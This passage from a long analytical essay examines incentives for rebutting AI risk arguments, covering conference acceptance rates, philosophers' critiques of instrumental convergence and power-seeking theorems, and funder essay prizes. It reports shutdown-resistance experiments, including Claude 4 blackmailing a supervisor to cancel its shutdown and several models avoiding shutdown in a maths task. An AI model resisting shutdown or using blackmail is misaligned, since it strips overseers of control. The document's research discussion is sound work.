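In 2025, the first year of its position paper track, NeurIPS considered 496 submissions in full and accepted 40 of them, or about 8%. The track received 657 submissions in total, according to *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* by its chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman (2025). They rejected 140 before review because the argument was hard to follow, the format was wrong, the title didn't match the argument, or the paper mainly promoted its authors' own method. They later reinstated a few. This early screening accounts for most of the difference between the number of papers submitted and the number considered in full.

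NeurIPS's main track accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025 (5,290 of 21,575), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). That was about three times the position paper track's rate.

These odds matter because authors do the work before they know whether they will get the credit. The imaginary researcher in the earlier example valued full conference credit at 8 weeks of work. The expected credit is therefore 0.245 × 8, or about 2 weeks, at main-track odds, and about 0.65 weeks at position-paper odds. The latter is less than the one week of credit the researcher expected for a rebuttal before any conference offered more, so the 2025 track would not have changed the decision.

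Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, which improves its odds of acceptance. If a paper had an independent 8% chance at each of three conferences, it would have a 22% chance of getting into at least one, compared with 57% for a paper with a 24.5% chance at each. But the chances aren't independent, because a paper that annoys one set of reviewers may well annoy the next. Each attempt also takes months.

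The acceptance rates of the two tracks are only roughly comparable. The position track's organisers deliberately accepted few papers to give each author more attention, including new ways of presenting the work and help with communicating it, whereas space had almost no effect on decisions in the main track. The 8% rate is also calculated without the papers that authors withdrew or the chairs screened out. The 40 accepted papers are 6% of all 657 submissions.

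The two tracks also attract different papers. An essay is usually quicker to write than a set of experiments is to run, so the position track may receive more weak submissions. A careful rebuttal by a respected researcher could have had a far better chance of acceptance than the average submission. But NeurIPS acknowledges rejecting some excellent papers that needed specialised expertise and so might have limited the discussion. A rebuttal of that kind, such as an answer to instrumental convergence that relied on decision theory, could have had a worse chance than average.

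The low acceptance rate also makes it harder to interpret a list with no rebuttals on it, since the list leaves out rejected papers. Suppose that researchers submitted ten rebuttals to a track, each with an 8% chance of acceptance. The probability that reviewers would reject all ten is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. With a 25% chance each, the probability falls to about 6%. For a track as selective as the one at NeurIPS in 2025, an empty list would therefore be compatible with a fair number of submitted rebuttals. If ICML's acceptance rate is closer to the main-track rate, the empty column for 2025 suggests that researchers submitted few rebuttals, or that reviewers were unusually hard on them.

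### Who reviewed the papers

NeurIPS (2026) reported that about 35% of the reviewers for its 2025 position paper track failed to respond. The chairs had to find emergency reviewers, and decisions came so late that some authors missed the deadline to submit their rejected papers elsewhere.

Authors also could not discuss the reviews with their reviewers. The organisers were worried about bias and about authors bullying reviewers, so they had replaced the usual exchange with a survey that area chairs read. If a reviewer thought instrumental convergence meant that machines would come to hate people, the author could use the survey to tell the area chair about the mistake, but could not discuss it with the reviewer.

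Many people thought the track was biased against technical topics. The organisers said they had turned away many technical papers because they belonged in the main track, but acknowledged the reviewer pool might have been skewed towards certain kinds of expertise. If it was, it lacked technical expertise, which wouldn't necessarily have hurt a rebuttal of an AI risk argument and might even have helped it, since such a rebuttal is mostly conceptual.

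For 2026, NeurIPS decided to recruit position paper reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks and to bring acceptance standards closer to theirs. It restored the discussion between authors and reviewers. Reviewers who are late with a position paper can now lose access to the reviews of their own papers, including those in the main track. The organisers put more weight on how well authors argue a position and less on whether it will start a conversation, and ask authors to explain why the topic deserves attention.

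Most of this should help a serious rebuttal. The shared reviewer pool helps only partly, because it brings in more people who can judge a claim about neural networks but not necessarily more who have read the AI risk literature. In its account of the 2025 main track, NeurIPS conceded that its existing reviewers may not be qualified to handle fast-growing new topics. But one of the 2026 position track's chairs, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher, so at least one organiser evaluates arguments professionally.

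### AI-written submissions in 2026

The 2026 NeurIPS track received about 970 submissions, nearly 50% more than in 2025. Language models may have caused much of the increase. NeurIPS had required people to write the final text themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. In June 2026, NeurIPS (2026) announced that it was rejecting 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking this rule. For another 123 (12.7%), it gave authors until 15 June to show that they had developed the content themselves, for example with earlier versions of the paper.

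The chairs relied mainly on Pangram, a program that divides a paper into passages and estimates whether AI wrote each one. In its default setting, Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the 2026 submissions, up from 8.2% in 2025. The chairs found that surprisingly high, so they ran it again on shorter passages of about 100 words, which makes it less likely to flag a whole page because of a few sentences. They rejected papers outright if Pangram flagged at least 90% of these passages. The threshold was lower when there was other evidence, such as a declaration from the authors that they had used no AI. In a trial on ten texts, Pangram flagged none of the permitted kinds of editing. The trial was small, but the chairs also cite audits that put Pangram's rate of false alarms below 0.1%.

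If none of the 123 authors could supply the evidence, 668 submissions would remain, barely more than the 657 received in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 2025 papers were also AI-written, but it suggests that interest in writing position papers by hand grew much less than total submissions did.

The rule also affects how much work a rebuttal takes. A researcher who has an objection but no spare weeks could now get a language model to draft the paper in an afternoon, which would sharply reduce *O*. The chairs object that reviewers then have to check whether the text means what its authors think it means. Under their policy, a sceptic can use AI to search the literature and test the objection, but still has to write the paper. This seems reasonable for a track that had just lost a third of its reviewers for a year, but it means the quickest way to produce a rebuttal doesn't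 earn venue credit at NeurIPS.

### Posting an essay without a conference

A researcher whose position paper was rejected used to be able to try posting it on arXiv instead, the free server where machine learning researchers usually share papers before publication. Moderators could decline position papers but accepted some. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced that it would consider a position paper only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted it. The section had been receiving large numbers of such papers, many of them written with AI.

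Conference reviewers therefore now also affect whether a rebuttal appears on arXiv. If they reject it, the author can still post it on a blog or on LessWrong, but it won't be on arXiv beside the author's other work, where colleagues would come across it. The rule doesn't apply to research papers with new results, so it makes an essay a riskier use of time than an experiment.

Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month, so an essay uses half of the month's allowance. This would make little difference to anyone who writes a few papers a year. It would be a problem for the head of a busy laboratory who submits every paper personally, though a co-author who hasn't reached the limit could submit the paper instead.

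The two arXiv rules could discourage rebuttals from now on, but they came too late to explain why ICML published none in July 2025.

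## Philosophers, whose journals reward refutation

A philosopher who can show that a well-known argument fails has a publishable paper. The paper needs no experiment, new method or call to action, and reviewers are used to checking whether one step of an argument follows from another. It earns about as much credit as any other article, and the philosopher would usually have spent the time writing another article of the same kind.

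The imaginary researcher in the earlier example would write a rebuttal only if it earned full credit from a publication venue and caused no trouble with an employer. A philosopher at a university roughly meets both conditions, although leading philosophy journals also reject most submissions. If incentives matter, philosophers should have written more rebuttals of AI risk arguments than machine learning researchers have, and they do seem to have. Müller and Cannon's paper on the meaning of "intelligence" was an early rebuttal. Several later ones dispute instrumental convergence, the second step of the core argument.

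### From a useful means to a catastrophe

The usual statement of instrumental convergence comes from Bostrom (2012), who infers from the usefulness of certain means that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into two claims and adds a third, which the argument for catastrophe needs:

1. Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make many different goals easier to achieve.
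2. Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Goal Realization is easy to accept, but Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can have many goals, and a means that serves one may damage the others. Gallow makes a similar point about effort in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might well help him get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work.

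Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires even more. Most people pursue money to some extent, for instance by having a job, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. So even a proof that every advanced AI would pursue some power wouldn't show that any would pursue enough to disempower humanity.

A defender can reply that people hold back because of scruples and limited abilities, and that a superintelligence might have neither. Some people suggested to Gallow that acquiring power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is assuming something about the agent's desires, which are supposed to be unknown. His answer seems only half right, because a more capable agent is also more likely to succeed, whatever it wants.

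Thorstad points out that an AI's goals can be wrong by a little or a lot. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but wouldn't threaten anyone. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the harm. Thorstad doubts that ordinary training mistakes would go that far, and notes that many of the standard examples of such mistakes involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests.

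He also tried one of Russell's scenarios on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

That is weak evidence, because a model may not do what it says it would do. Another June paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026), describes an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 4. The model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Presumably the same model would have disapproved of blackmail if asked about it.

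### An agent with random desires

Gallow grants defenders of the AI risk argument one of their main assumptions, that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will want. He imagines an agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia would be likely to make. Each possible world $W$ gets a score $D(W)$ for how well it satisfies Sia's desires, and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score:

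$$EU(A) = \sum_W D(W)\,P_A(W)$$

Here $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if Sia does $A$. "At random" means that every world has the same average score, scores above and below the average are equally likely, and the score of one world gives no information about the score of any other. The last assumption is doubtful, since an agent that likes one world would presumably also like an almost identical one.

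Given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. If the scores follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. Gallow measures predictability by $\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$, which is 1 for an act with a certain result and ½ for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. When an act could lead to many worlds, their good and bad scores tend to average out, so it is less often the best or worst option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the three available acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

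Sia also tends to keep its desires, at least in simple cases, because a future Sia with different desires would make choices that the present one likes less. And it tends, sometimes strongly, to prefer acts that leave it more choices later. Suppose Sia can take only one of ten prizes, offered one a day. If its scores for the prizes all come from the same random process, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so Sia waits on the first day 90% of the time.

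Defenders will say that this is their point, since a machine that is switched off has no choices left. Gallow replies that preferring to have more choices isn't the same as preferring to survive. In his example, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, after surviving, get the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because playing may lead to more choices. The example is clever but odd, because risking death opens up more choices than safety does. In most real decisions, one would expect the opposite. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face, so we can't tell from his mathematics which kind is more common.

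He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false". The part he finds most plausible is that agents will protect their own goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### The power-seeking theorems

Instrumental convergence is part of the case for AI risk, and some researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known attempt in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

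Their theorem is about an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. Being switched off is a state with no exit. However the rewards are assigned to states, if you shuffle them in every possible way, then in most of the shuffles the agent does at least as well by going where it can reach more states. For example, if a patient agent can either switch off or settle permanently in any of nine other states, and all ten rewards are different, the off state has the highest reward in only one shuffle out of ten.

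Thorstad's 2024 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to such results. The paper on power-seeking, which seems to be a later version, makes three objections to Turner's theorem. One is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown and doesn't show that an AI would want to disempower people.

Thorstad also objects to the shuffling of values. A person who would help an old lady across the street might rob, blackmail or murder her if their values were shuffled. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make that person, with the values they actually have, much more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI that has learned reasonable values, even imperfectly.

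He also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland. Engineers replace the off state with a huge network of harmless states, which the AI can never leave and where it can only count sheep. The theorem then implies that most agents will tend to go to Dreamland. Either this is correct and the engineers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a clever agent would see that counting sheep forever is much like being off, and the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. This looks like a strong objection to any argument that relies on counting states.

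Turner had already criticised the result himself. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a LessWrong post about it. He called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a very unrealistic picture of the role of rewards in training. He also mentioned a follow-up paper that treated rewards more realistically. So a machine learning researcher made a damaging technical criticism of a published AI risk argument in a forum post, where it would earn him no credit as a publication. The incentive explanation predicts this, though it is only one case, and the argument was Turner's own.

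### Whether an AI would let people switch it off

In the paper on shutdown, Thorstad examines the fourth step of the core argument. He asks whether an AI would resist being switched off when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe and people had asked it to stop. Evidence that a model sometimes resists shutdown doesn't settle that question.

The experiment he examines most closely is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything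 else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the prompt included instructions on exactly how to comply.

Thorstad concludes that most of the problem came from one model on one task where nothing harmful was at stake. That is fair, but all three models came out in 2025 and have much more capable successors, so the experiment is limited evidence for either side.

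He also answers two theorems about shutdown. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will try to stop people from pressing its off button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asked it to stop, and then prefer to stop, because the request was a sign of danger or because it cared what people wanted. This requires the AI to care at least a little about people. Thorstad says defenders need to argue that it wouldn't, because Thornley's theorem doesn't establish this.

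The other theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that would produce the right behaviour in training. Its training would then give it no guidance on how to act in a new situation. Thorstad cites machine learning research to argue that current models do apply what they learned in training to such situations. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

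### Tarsney's reply

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow's paper and the 2024 version of Thorstad's. Tarsney calls both critiques "primarily negative". Gallow and Thorstad argue that the claim about power-seeking lacks support, not that AI won't seek power. Tarsney agrees that nobody had given a satisfactory general argument for the claim, and tries to supply one.

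In his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. He tries four versions of this definition. Under all four, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and under three it is more likely to. But the definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose A, where it can rule that outcome out, because in B the outcome would still have a probability of at least 1/6. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome will choose B, where its chance of success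 is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Nobody can say which position random agents are more likely to choose without knowing something about how their goals arise.

The important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better position than that, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks we could learn a lot from instrumental convergence about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world, but relatively little about one that has to live among many rivals. People who worry about superintelligence usually have the first kind in mind. Thorstad's 2026 paper on power-seeking doesn't list this reply among its references, although Tarsney thanks Thorstad for comments on a draft.

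Tarsney also says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Critics who show only that the argument is unproven don't rule out such a chance. However, he doesn't defend the rest of the case for catastrophe, and he notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings.

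Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also regard the matter as open, writing that the exact force of these arguments "remains under investigation". They sympathise with the idea that an AI might want power, but not enough to seek human extinction, much as a country can seek power without wiping out all its competitors.

### How much the comparison supports the incentive explanation

Gallow and Thorstad found a gap in one of the main steps of the AI risk argument, and Tarsney, who partly defends the step, agrees that the gap was there. So the strongest version of the no-answer explanation, that nobody who looks closely finds anything wrong with the argument, is false. A weaker version could still be true, because the critics have not shown that a superintelligence would be safe, and Tarsney's reply is most convincing for the kind of AI that people fear most.

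The exchange also casts doubt on the dismissal explanation. If the argument were too weak to deserve an answer, a short refutation should have settled the matter. The basic objection, that useful things aren't always worth pursuing, fits in a paragraph. But working out how much it weakens the argument took several papers and a good deal of mathematics, and by June 2025 Tarsney had restored part of the argument.

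*Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, published Gallow's paper and Thorstad's earlier attack on the assumption of runaway growth in machine intelligence, which fits the idea that rebuttals appear where journals reward them. But the credit comes slowly. Thorstad's critique of the power-seeking theorems was a working paper in 2024, and there is still no journal listed on the 2026 version.

Fellowships and research institutes also gave philosophers an incentive to criticise these arguments. Gallow wrote his paper on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the 2023 statement on extinction. The centre's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* describes fellows who "critique and build on" the existing literature and reports that they had produced eighteen papers. It also mentions a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which one of the fellows edited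 with Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, says the institute is "just as interested" in careful work arguing against these risks as in work arguing for them.

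This money supports a broad version of the incentive explanation, since philosophers with paid time give up less to write a rebuttal. But it also makes it harder to tell how much the journals contributed. The money may also affect which rebuttals get written. A philosopher who thinks the whole subject is silly probably wouldn't apply for a fellowship in AI safety, and might not get one. This could partly explain why published critics tend to ask for better arguments instead of saying there is nothing to worry about. Still, one fellow called a central thesis of the field "mostly false" and doesn't seem to have felt much pressure to be polite.

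Philosophers also spend years learning to find flaws in arguments, so writing a rebuttal takes them less effort than it would take an engineer. The position paper track at ICML offered credit to people who mostly lack that training, and its 2025 list contained no rebuttals. Philosophers, who have had both the credit and the training, and in some cases paid time, have produced several. Venue credit may help, but it doesn't appear to be enough by itself.

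The philosophers' papers also leave work that machine learning researchers are better placed to do. Turner's objection to his own theorem came from knowing how training works. Gallow ends by calling for empirical research on what future AI systems are likely to want, if they want anything. Thorstad's evidence on that question comes from other people's experiments and a few questions to GPT-4o. A machine learning researcher could train models in different ways and test whether the models still show concern for people in unfamiliar situations, when they are acting and not just answering questions.

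## Cash prizes for changing funders' minds, 2022 and 2023

The main burden of writing a rebuttal is usually the time it takes, and a funder can pay for that time. In 2022 and 2023, two charitable funders that were spending heavily on AI risk offered cash for essays that changed their minds about it. Because a prize doesn't count as a publication, the contests are a rough test of what researchers do when someone offers to pay for their time but the career rewards stay much the same.

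In the decision rule, a prize adds one term to the benefits:

$$C + V + pM > O + R + E$$

Here *M* is the prize in weeks of the researcher's pay, and *p* is the researcher's own estimate of the chance of winning it. The imaginary researcher from the earlier example had benefits worth 4 weeks' pay and drawbacks worth 12, so *pM* would have to be more than 8 weeks' pay.

### The Future Fund's offer

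The Future Fund was funded mainly by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. He thought other people had not scrutinised those views enough, and that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. He had also heard people argue that speculation about future AI is foolish, and that experts could easily explain the errors but "can't be bothered to seriously engage". He hoped the prizes would test that argument.

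Beckstead published his own probabilities and offered money to anyone who moved them far enough in either direction.

| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it will end humanity or drastically reduce its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
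| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

There was also $200,000 for a "canonical critique" of any of these positions, even if it moved no probability past a threshold. Beckstead listed pieces by the economist Robin Hanson, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky, and Garfinkel as examples of earlier work that might have qualified. None of the three is a machine learning researcher, which fits Garfinkel's complaint that sceptics in the field hadn't written down their objections.

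The top prizes were large enough to matter even to well-paid people. Open Philanthropy's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists a stipend of $40,000 a year for PhD students in machine learning, which is about $770 a week, so eight weeks come to about $6,150. For a researcher at an AI company who earns $400,000 a year (an illustrative figure), eight weeks come to about $61,500. Dividing these amounts by each prize gives the chance of winning at which an entry starts to pay:

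| Prize | Student on $40,000 | Researcher on $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| $500,000 | 1.2% | 12% |
| $200,000 | 3% | 31% |
| $50,000 (first prize in the 2023 contest) | 12% | never pays |

A student who thought they had a 1 in 200 chance of winning the top prize should have entered, as should an industry researcher who thought they had a 1 in 20 chance. Somebody who thinks the AI risk argument has an obvious flaw should rate their chances higher than that, unless they expect the judges to miss the flaw or refuse to acknowledge it.

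Beckstead acknowledged that entrants could doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake. So he arranged for Good Judgment Inc. to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to review the most popular entries independently. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the big prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. This gave entrants some protection, but it paid less than the prize it replaced and covered only one entrant for each claim. Beckstead also conceded that superforecasters had proved themselves only on short-term questions.

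He also asked readers to predict why the contest might fail. One commenter thought three months was enough for people who already had a counterargument in mind or partly drafted, but not for people who still had to work one out. That makes the contest a fairly good test of the incentive explanation.

Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already asked outside experts to review its reports on AI, and that several had been scathing. Dietrich Vollrath, an economist, rated the chance of explosive economic growth as "Like 0% low". Beckstead still relied on those reports, so an expert might reasonably have concluded that one more critical review would change nothing. (The reports' author replied that he had answered every review, and that the reviews were kinder than the quotations suggested.)

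Beckstead didn't promise to read everything. He planned to rely partly on people he trusted to point out the good entries, and to look for arguments that were getting a lot of positive attention. One reader said this made them much less likely to write anything.

### What came in before FTX collapsed

At least two academic computer scientists responded. LessWrong's page of posts tagged *Future Fund Worldview Prize* includes a sceptical essay by Boaz Barak, a computer science professor at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there. The page also includes Grace's list of gaps in the risk argument.

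EA Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) lists about twenty more entries from the effective altruists' forum. One user posted five of them in October 2022, most arguing that AGI was not close, and readers gave them between 0 and 13 points. Under Beckstead's plan, probably nobody at the fund would have read them. But a long essay arguing that the risk was only about 1.6% got 111 points, more than an entry by Marius Hobbhahn arguing that AGI would come sooner (85). Readers would evidently reward a sceptic who wrote in a style they were used to.

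FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, about seven weeks into a contest planned to last thirteen. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note to the contest announcement saying the prizes would very probably not be paid. One person had already spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and had planned to spend five more. Most people write to a deadline, so the contest probably ended before most entrants would have finished, and its results are weak evidence against the incentive explanation.

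### Open Philanthropy's smaller contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy announced its own contest, partly so that the work people had already done would not be wasted. It offered far less money, a total of $225,000 for six prizes, two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Entrants could write about the probability of AGI by 2043, or of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

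An anonymous panel of the funder's own staff judged the essays. Their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The other rules were more favorable to critics. The staff promised to look at every submission, and an essay could win by clarifying a concept or identifying what a disagreement depended on, as a good rebuttal does, even if no judge's estimate changed.

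Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions. The mean payout per submission was about $1,670 ($225,000 / 135), and the average entrant had a 4.4% chance of winning anything, roughly half the chance of getting a position paper into NeurIPS in 2025. The mean payout is about two weeks' stipend for the student and about one day's pay for the researcher on $400,000.

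Neither amount is close to eight weeks' pay. A strong student might still have entered, because a 12% chance of a first prize would have been enough to justify the time. The industry researcher would have lost money even with a guaranteed first prize. So the 2023 contest did little to reduce the opportunity cost for the people whose silence is most puzzling, and a poor turnout among them would be weak evidence about anything other than that cost.

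### The winners

Eight people wrote the six winning essays:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize for an argument about interest rates. Halperin and Mazlish were doctoral students in economics, and Chow was studying at Stanford. People who expect to be far richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save, so a widespread belief that transformative AI was near should push long-term interest rates up. Rates were low, and the three concluded that markets did not expect such AI within 30 years.
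- Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, won the other first prize. He was a doctoral student in computer science.
- Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, won a second prize. Deceptive alignment means that an AI hides its real goals and behaves well in training so as to pursue them later.
- Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist finishing a doctorate at Stanford, won a second prize for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from how often comparable things have happened.
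- Michael Cohen, an AI researcher with an Oxford doctorate, won a third prize for arguing that AI trained only to imitate people is probably safe.
- Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, won a third prize for the essay with the 1.6% estimate, which he had written for the Future Fund. His background was in health economics.

Only Pope and Cohen were clearly machine learning researchers, though Wheaton's occupation is uncertain. Five of the six essays argued that the risk was lower, either overall or from one kind of system or one route to disaster, and the essay on interest rates argued that AGI was further away.

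The judges asked for challenges to their own view and paid for them, which should reassure sceptics who feared that a funder of AI risk work would reward only alarm. Schukraft warns that the judges did not endorse every argument, and sometimes liked an essay because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected. A critic could therefore win without changing the judges' minds.

Bates's essay didn't require much knowledge of AI. He surveyed 42 people interested in the subject about six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Multiplying their average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. But people are very unsure about each step, and a low value for any one step makes the whole product low.

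Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The risk is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half of them and 81% in the remaining quarter. The average is 25%, yet in three cases out of four the risk is 9% or less. Bates used the same reasoning to conclude that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

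This is correct given his assumptions, but someone who doesn't know which world they are in should still act on the average, which is 25% in the example. Bates expected most worthwhile work on AI risk to remain worthwhile. He took the probability of each step from people who follow the subject, without asking whether any of their reasons were bad, so the essay makes an important statistical point but is not a rebuttal.

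Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) took a sceptical position in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* but did not win a prize. They multiplied the probabilities of a long series of technical and political steps, each between 16% and 95%, and got 0.4%. This method is weak because almost any event looks improbable when divided into enough steps. An estimate of when AGI will arrive also does not answer the claim that it would be dangerous.

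### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Pope's essay is the clearest example of a machine learning researcher being paid for a rebuttal. It argues against the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept it in line with human wishes stop working. People who expect this often point to human evolution. Natural selection improved brains slowly over millions of years, and then humans went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

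Pope replies that this jump had a particular cause. An animal learns throughout its life, but when it dies, nearly everything it has learned dies too, and only its genes carry over. Human culture got around this by letting each generation teach the next. He estimates the difference roughly. If a brain makes two small updates a second, then over a 20-year generation it makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

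while evolution makes one. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning passes to the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. The ability was there all along, and was going to waste.

AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training a model for a billion steps, deleting it, and starting again with one small change to the design, so they have no comparable waste to recover. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing in total to tune GPT-4 beforehand as it did for the final run. Each new model also uses far more computing than the one before, so even perfect reuse of the old work would help only modestly.

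He compares the analogy to worrying that cars will explode because one manufacturer's cars did, when that manufacturer was run by "insane space clowns" who fitted landmines as hubcaps. Once you know about the landmines, those explosions are no evidence that other manufacturers' cars will explode.

The explanation of the human jump is plausible, though it separates humans too sharply from other animals, since chimpanzees and whales also learn from their elders. His conclusion that nobody should cite evolution at all when forecasting AI is more doubtful. Someone can understand why the human jump happened and still suspect that something similar could happen with AI for a different reason.

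Pope does think AI progress could become very fast for different reasons, if AI systems did much of the research on AI or gathered their own training data. He expects such a takeoff to be less abrupt than the human one, and expects current safety methods mostly to keep working through it. To support this, he lists eight methods for making AI systems behave and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts that none of the advances would ruin any of the methods. He didn't test these 88 combinations, but he pointed out that others could start doing so at once.

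Pope weakens one reason for believing that AI will quickly move far beyond human ability. He doesn't address the core argument's claims about seeking power or resisting shutdown, and he didn't set out to. The essay is still a rebuttal of the argument it addresses.

The prize probably didn't prompt Pope to write it, because his *V* in the decision rule was already high. He had criticised evolutionary analogies on LessWrong before. In a podcast interview that June, Filan (2023) introduced him as a leading researcher behind shard theory, an approach to AI alignment that compares training an AI with how a person learns during life. In Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1% and said he thought it "morally important" to bring better-informed views into the debate.

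Cohen was also an insider. In 2022 he had argued, with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, that a sufficiently advanced AI trained to maximise reward would probably be catastrophic, so his essay on imitation describes an exception to a danger he takes seriously. Wheaton developed his essay from one of his earlier posts. Of the winners, Bates most clearly wrote his essay because of a contest, and he came from health economics. The money seems to have attracted someone with a useful tool from another field, but it did not visibly attract a machine learning researcher who had an answer ready and had stayed out of the debate.

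### Paying experts and forecasters to argue

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. From June to October 2022, the organisers paid 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity to estimate the risks and try to persuade each other. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and later saw other teams' arguments.

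A tournament like this largely removes the opportunity cost of engaging, since participants are paid and have months to do it. They also become much more familiar with the argument, because someone on the other side is trying to explain it to them. Opinions still hardly moved, and the median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert.

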